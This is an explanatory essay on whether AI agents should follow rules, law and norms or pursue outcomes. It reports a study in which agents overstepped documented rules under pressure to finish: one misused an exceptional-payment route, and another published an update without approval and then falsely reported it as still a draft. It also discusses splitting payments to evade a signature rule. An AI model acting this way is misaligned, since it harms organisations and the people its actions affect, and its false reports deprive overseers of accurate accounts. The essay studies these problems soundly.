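Lee and colleagues also varied the pressure to finish. In some runs, they told the agent to keep going until the task was done, and it received up to six automatic reminders if it stopped early. Each reminder was labelled as coming from the software, not the user. The table shows the average violation rate for 12 models.

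| Where the rule appears | No pressure to finish | Pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| An internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The averages combine two very different groups of models. Without pressure, six models broke the documents' rules in 50% to 66% of runs, and the other six did so in 0.5% to 6.2%. With pressure, the rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

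Ignorance of the rules explains almost none of the violations. Under pressure to finish, the models broke a documented rule 1,016 times. In 98.3% of those cases, the text of the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. A language model read a sample of the transcripts and found that in 87 of 98 violations of documented rules, the agent had written down the rule before acting.

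That sample included only tasks on which the agent broke the rule under pressure but followed it without pressure. Many violations happened both with and without pressure, and the sample doesn't show how often the agent wrote down the rule in those cases. The finding about rules on the screen covers every violation of a documented rule under pressure.

In one run, the model Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures and had only one. It tried to sign in the name of an authorised person, but the tool rejected the signature, so the model stopped and reported that one was missing. After the second reminder, it considered an option for exceptional payments, noted that the documents reserved it for payments the bank had returned, and used it anyway. When the user stated the rule instead, the same model withheld the payment through all six reminders.

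So the model had the rule both times and was able to keep it, but the source of the rule differed. Even without pressure, Gemma 4 31B, a larger related model, broke 1.5% of the rules when the user stated them and 66.0% of the same rules when they appeared in documents. The agents most often gave the user's goal as a reason, citing it in 83% of the sampled violations. They behaved like a BOID agent that ranks a user's wishes above an organisation's obligations. The reasons an agent writes down may not be what caused its behaviour, but the effect of moving the rule was measured independently of those reasons.

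This matters for proposals that AI systems should follow the law, because most laws are like the rules in the documents. The person giving an agent a task rarely mentions the laws that apply and cannot waive them.

Agents broke rules more often under pressure to finish, even though the pressure gave them no new permission. Half of the tasks that an agent failed only under pressure went wrong before any reminder arrived, so the initial instructions to finish were enough to cause these failures. When the software sent only the label that marks a reminder, without telling the agent to continue, the frequency of violations hardly changed.

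An organisation also cannot rely on agents to report accurately what they have done. In 60 of the 178 final reports in the sample, the agent falsely claimed to have followed the rule. In another run, gpt-oss-120b published a status update without the required approval, sent it to more than 6,000 email subscribers, and reported that the update was still a draft.

Lee and colleagues measured violations by checking whether the protected item had changed, so the main results don't depend on a language model's judgement. But every task with a rule forced a conflict, which most office work doesn't do. They ran each task once in each condition, used one piece of software to run the agents, and tested only models that anyone can download.

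Much of the evidence on the leading commercial models comes from the companies that make them. OpenAI reports in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope.

### Limits on options, or penalties?

Li and colleagues recommend training agents to treat ethical, legal and safety requirements as limits on which strategies are available, rather than as penalties to trade off against the task. Supervised Pac-Man has such limits and chooses only among lawful moves, while the merchant takes the wood if the reward is high enough. An agent that treats requirements as limits comes very close to the definition of an obedient agent. Claude Opus 4.7's results on one test and GLM 5.3's on the other suggest that trained models can come close to behaving this way, at least in those scenarios. Neither test shows which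 part of their training was responsible.

A designer can also supervise some of a language-model agent's commands without listing all of them. A supervisor for the grant payment would need to check how many people had signed, whether the bank had returned the payment, and which command the agent was about to send. The payment system could supply these facts, and a few rules would then block both the ordinary payment and the misuse of the exception, whatever the agent had concluded about the user's wishes.

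Rules about the content of an agent's work are harder to supervise. In the clinical trial, changing a laboratory result is legitimate if the old value was a typing error. A supervisor that sees only the command can't tell a correction from a forgery, so it would have to block both or check the value against the original laboratory report.

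## Should an AI system follow social rules or pursue the best outcome?

Training an agent to follow rules is worth the effort only if people want it to follow them. A designer could instead build a system that estimates what people ideally want and brings it about. Such a system would stop at a red light only when stopping served people best.

The most ambitious version is *coherent extrapolated volition*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. An AI far more capable than people would work out what humanity would want if everyone knew more, thought faster and were closer to the person they wish to be. It would act on the wishes that agree with one another. Yudkowsky's ideal doesn't depend on the norms in force, unlike the ideal situations of deontic logic, so the AI might conclude that people would be better off without some of those norms.

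### Norms that suit a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those norms. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, for example, and an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant.

One premise is that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, and revise them as they learn. Someone who takes up an art form may come to love pieces that used to bore her. A system that aims to satisfy her preferences has to choose between the old and new ones, and the preferences themselves don't determine which.

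Another premise is that the preferences of different people don't combine into a single scale. The usual argument that they do comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose each person's preferences fit a utility function Uᵢ, which gives every outcome x a number, and suppose the AI system's preferences fit one too. Suppose also that everyone has the same beliefs about the facts, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum:

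U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people have such functions, since someone choosing between two careers may find neither better without considering them equal. They add that comparing one person's utility with another's needs a moral justification, which the theorem doesn't provide. They also consider the project impractical, because planning for everybody's preferences at once would take too much computation and nobody with a realistic chance of building such a system has an incentive to make it impartial.

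Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already train language models on norms, although the developers describe the method as learning preferences. Developers typically ask people to compare a model's answers and then train the model to produce answers that such people would rate highly. The raters mostly apply standards for an assistant, judging whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than whether they would personally want it. The researchers suggest that a good assistant also recognises its uncertainty about what the user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, and may refuse to harm others.

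They claim that people can agree on norms more easily than on a ranking of all outcomes. A butcher and a vegetarian may never agree on how much an animal's life matters, but both can accept that a shopping assistant should buy what its owner orders and report the ingredients honestly. When a system hardly affects anyone but its user, people don't need to agree at all, because each can use a different system.

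### Societies that don't agree

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) starts from how societies already function. It defines appropriateness as a community's shared sense of how to behave in a given situation. This includes explicit rules, such as laws, and implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation.

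Their main premise is that people disagree fundamentally about values, and that more information or time to think wouldn't always end the disagreement. They draw on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that people hold their own culture's morality as a whole and don't easily notice which parts other cultures share. He denied that each culture builds its morality on a small shared core. Societies still hold together because norms, courts and legislatures settle conflicts between people who continue to disagree.

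Yudkowsky illustrated the opposite view with a story. Religious fundamentalists are about to complete a superintelligent AI when they imagine that an atheist is building it instead. They ask what argument could persuade the atheist not to impose his values on them, and realise that the same argument applies to their own project. Both sides end up refraining from imposing their values. Leibo and colleagues don't expect real moral conflicts to be resolved this way. If such conflicts persist, a system that pursues one estimate of the best outcome imposes some people's values on everyone else.

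Leibo and colleagues therefore favour many AI systems that different communities can adapt. A comedy-writing assistant, for example, should behave differently from a kindergarten assistant. Every decision about a shared system will still give some people an option they didn't want, and they think a society has to keep those people engaged.

The proposal also assumes that AI systems can learn unwritten norms. In 2016, safety researchers worried that it would be difficult to design a reward that made a cleaning robot throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone for its owner. Leibo and colleagues observe that a language model can already identify which object probably belongs to somebody, and that a designer can tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

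This is a good argument against looking for one hidden goal that all humanity shares, but a weaker one against judging by outcomes, because Leibo and colleagues value appropriateness largely for its results. They credit it with preventing conflict and helping societies flourish, and criticise it where it does neither.

### Agents that obey the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that AI systems take their rules from the law. Under their proposal, an AI agent should be loyal to the person or organisation it works for but refuse to break important laws on their behalf. They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever doing so serves its employer and it expects to get away with it. A henchman may still obey most laws most of the time.

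The argument has three main premises:

- AI systems can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability, so nobody has to translate each law into code.
- Agents won't reliably follow the law unless designers make them do so. Training may fail, and an agent that faithfully does what its employer wants will break the law for an employer who wants that.
- In a republic, the law is a more legitimate source of constraints than values chosen by an AI company, because elected representatives make it and independent courts review it.

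To illustrate the last premise, they cite the 2024 controversy over Google's Gemini image generator, which portrayed German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. Critics objected that Google's employees were building their own political values into a product that everyone would use.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that people who disagree about ethics still mostly agree on where to find the law, and that courts can settle disputes about what it means, while ethics has no comparable procedure. They don't expect the law to end disagreement over values.

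They don't ask agents to obey every law perfectly, and they consider it much more important that agents obey laws against murder than laws against jaywalking. They are most confident about government work, where they want officials to show that an agent follows the law before deploying it. Human employees sometimes refuse illegal orders, and replacing them with agents that obey such orders would remove that protection.

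Commenters on O'Keefe's earlier post *Law-Following AI 1* debated whether the law adds anything if an AI already follows human preferences. One side argued that such an AI would comply with any obviously good law anyway. The other replied that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that ignore it and pursue their own objectives. The first argument is right if the AI estimates human preferences correctly, so the law matters most when the AI gets those preferences wrong.

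Hernandez Delgado (2025) later examined the proposal's legal basis, which gives agents duties without making them legal persons, and whether compliance is technically feasible, in *The Law-Following AI Framework*. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves acknowledge that current training methods can't guarantee compliance. But these methods also can't guarantee that a system will pursue what people ideally want, so this difficulty isn't a reason to prefer outcomes over rules. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises discussions among more than forty scholars without claiming that they reached a consensus.

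### When disobedience helps

The case for pursuing outcomes is easiest to see with one person and one robot. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, model a person who repeatedly gives a robot orders. In each round, the robot hears the order and decides whether to obey. Both want the same thing, which is a high value of

R(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a)

Here φ(s, a) lists the features of action a in situation s, and θ contains the weight that the person gives to each feature. The person knows θ, but the robot has to learn about it from the person's orders.

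People sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences. In the model, the probability that a person orders an action is proportional to exp(value/β). When β is close to zero, the person almost always orders the best action, and when β is very large, the orders are almost random.

Suppose the robot buys lunch for an owner who gives taste a weight of 2 and cheapness a weight of 1. A curry scores 3 for taste and 1 for cheapness, so it is worth 7 to her. A sandwich scores 1 and 2, so it is worth 4. With β = 2, the value in the paper's experiments, she orders the sandwich about 18% of the time. A robot that knew her weights would buy the curry every day and average about 0.55 points a day more than one that always obeyed.

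A real robot would have to estimate the weights. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that makes the best use of its evidence never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one, and does better unless the person always gives the best order. Estimation methods that take less computation also eventually reach the maximum possible gain if their estimates converge on the true weights. By then the robot obeys only when the order is the best option. The gain comes entirely from disobedience, because a robot that always obeys can't improve on the person's decisions.

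These guarantees require the robot's model to include everything its owner cares about. Suppose the owner is allergic to nuts and the curry contains them, but the robot's model covers only taste and price. Her other orders show that she cares about taste, so the robot treats her order for the sandwich as a mistake and buys the curry.

Milli and colleagues simulated robots with too many and too few features, and found that the two errors have opposite effects:

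| Features in the robot's model | How often it obeys | Reward compared with blind obedience |
|---|---|---|
| The right ones | less and less, until it follows only the best orders | higher |
| The right ones and some irrelevant ones | more than with the right model | higher, and eventually by the same amount |
| Only some of the right ones | less than it should | can be lower |

They conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few, and they offer a test for missing ones. Suppose three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No set of weights makes the middle action better than both of the others, so a person who orders it has either made a mistake or cares about something the model omits. The robot therefore obeys its first ten orders and checks each one separately for a set of weights that would explain it. If it often finds none, it continues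 to obey. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

In the long term, Milli and colleagues want robots to decide intelligently when to obey, but they recommend that robots "err on the side of obedience" until the models are good enough.

### From orders to norms

Following an owner's orders is different from following a social norm. An owner who is late for work might order her car to run a red light, and a car that disobeyed her but served her preferences might also run it. The theorem compares these two ways of serving one person. It doesn't cover rules such as traffic law, which protect other people from that person, so either robot in the model could harm others on its owner's behalf.

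Applying the theorem to norms requires treating a norm as an imperfect order from society and assuming that society has a single set of weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues and Leibo and colleagues both reject that assumption. The theorem applies better to a small group with a shared goal. If the staff of a clinic all want the shortest safe waiting times, a scheduling system might serve them better by sometimes departing from a clumsy rule about appointments.

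The simplified model that Milli and colleagues analyse omits one reason for keeping rules, which is that other people rely on them. Each round in the model is independent, so disobedience in one round has no effect on later rounds. But if cars ran red lights whenever they calculated that it was safe, other drivers could rely less on a green light, even if every calculation was correct. A system that pursues outcomes could take this loss of trust into account, but it would have to estimate how much its own behaviour contributes to it.

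Milli and colleagues didn't prove their finding about missing features for social norms, but the same reasoning applies. A delivery robot may find no benefit in a rule against stopping on textured paving if its model leaves out blind pedestrians, who use the paving to find their way. If an agent finds no benefit in many rules, its model is probably incomplete. This supports keeping a rule by default when its purpose is unclear.

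### Bad rules

An obedient agent follows bad rules as faithfully as good ones. Leibo and colleagues point out that past societies considered slavery appropriate. They also cite research showing that women volunteer for unrewarding tasks at work, and are asked to do them, more often than men. An AI assistant that learned what was appropriate from a workplace with this pattern might always ask a woman to take the minutes. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that many immoral acts are legal and that the law sometimes requires immoral acts.

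Pursuing outcomes doesn't automatically avoid this problem, because the system learns what people want from the same society. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, people adapt their preferences to oppressive conditions, so the women in the office may say they don't mind. The system could estimate what they would want in better conditions, but its designers would have to decide which conditions count as better. People can find a bad law and campaign against it because it is public, but they would find it harder to spot a bad assumption inside a system's estimate of their ideal preferences.

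The proposals also limit which rules an agent should follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour an account on which designers must justify a norm to everyone it affects, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. This excludes slavery, but it also means an agent can't simply adopt the norms it observes, and somebody has to decide which ones meet this standard. O'Keefe and colleagues rely on existing law, which is easier to identify. But their argument from legitimacy applies to republics and gives no reason to build law-following agents for a dictatorship.

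A designer can also let an agent refuse lawful tasks that are seriously wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues allow this, since they don't claim that the law should be the only constraint or that agents should do no moral reasoning. Refusing is usually less dangerous than breaking the law to produce a better result, because a person can often do the task the agent declined. But if the law requires the agent to act, refusing breaks the law, and the designer has to decide in advance whether to allow it.

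These replies don't fully answer the objection. People have helped to change unjust laws by breaking them, and O'Keefe and colleagues think some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to develop. They therefore doubt that an agent should avoid everything it predicts may be unlawful. Officials can also weaken an unjust law by quietly declining to enforce it. Replacing those officials with obedient agents would remove that check, and making the agents more obedient would make the problem worse.

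### Cases that no rule covers

Suppose a city has no rule about where delivery robots may wait, and one of them stops on a wheelchair ramp. If the robot checks only for prohibitions, it will stay there.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an agent could follow the norms people *would* agree to if they negotiated, an idea known as *virtual bargaining*. If a robot blocked a ramp, wheelchair users would lose access to the pavement, while moving the robot would take its owner a few seconds, so both sides would presumably agree to keep ramps clear. This spares everyone an actual negotiation.

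O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the agent predict how a court would rule. The agent would have to ignore any improper influence on the court when making this prediction, since a plan to bribe the judge doesn't make an act legal. They also see two practical problems. Some questions about what a government may do are unlikely ever to reach a court, and if every agent followed the latest ruling, a single judge could change the behaviour of all of them at once. They suggest that a randomly chosen panel of judges should hear such cases first.

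Both methods require some of the estimation that rules were supposed to avoid, because an agent can't work out what people would agree to without estimating what they want. But the agent makes these estimates only where the settled rules don't cover a case, and it still has to respect those rules. If it guesses wrong about the ramp, the city can pass a rule to correct it.

The agent then has to learn about the new rule. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which builds on the criticism by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, points out that training on people's preferences captures them only as they were when developers collected the data. Users and the world then change, but the trained system doesn't update automatically. An agent that learns norms only in training has the same problem. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to search for current laws as they work, which helps with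 written rules. An agent can't look up unwritten norms in the same way, so it would need continuing feedback from the people around it.

### Keeping the letter of a rule

Suppose a company requires a second signature on every payment above £10,000. An agent that has to pay an £18,000 invoice makes two payments of £9,000. Neither payment breaks the rule, but together they defeat its purpose.

Leibo and colleagues consider fears of excessive literalism out of date because modern systems understand what people mean much better than early writers on AI safety expected. Those writers often compared AI to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for and regretted it. Better understanding makes agents less likely to exploit loopholes by accident, but an agent can understand why the company wants two signatures and still split the invoice to get the task done. Gemma 4 12B misused the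 exceptional payment route in much the same way.

Agents that pursue outcomes can exploit loopholes too. In practice, their designers have to give them some measure of success, and an agent can score well on it without doing what the designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot judged only on how clean the floor is can score well even if it throws away a phone.

O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that people need a way to tell whether an agent is trying in good faith to follow the law or merely rationalising what it wants to do, but they leave the method for future research. One partial remedy is to have the agent judge its whole plan instead of each step. An auditor who saw both payments would probably treat them as one, and the agent could predict this by asking itself how the auditor would react.

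Appealing to a rule's purpose can also weaken the rule. A car might run a red light at an empty crossing because the light is there for safety and nobody is nearby. A designer can prevent this by letting a rule's purpose add restrictions but never remove them. The agent would then follow the wording of every rule and reject any plan that clearly defeated a rule's purpose, so it would wait at the light and not split the invoice. If the light was stuck on red, the car would have to wait until somebody with authority waved it through. That delay would be tolerable for a bus, but an ambulance would need a written exception.
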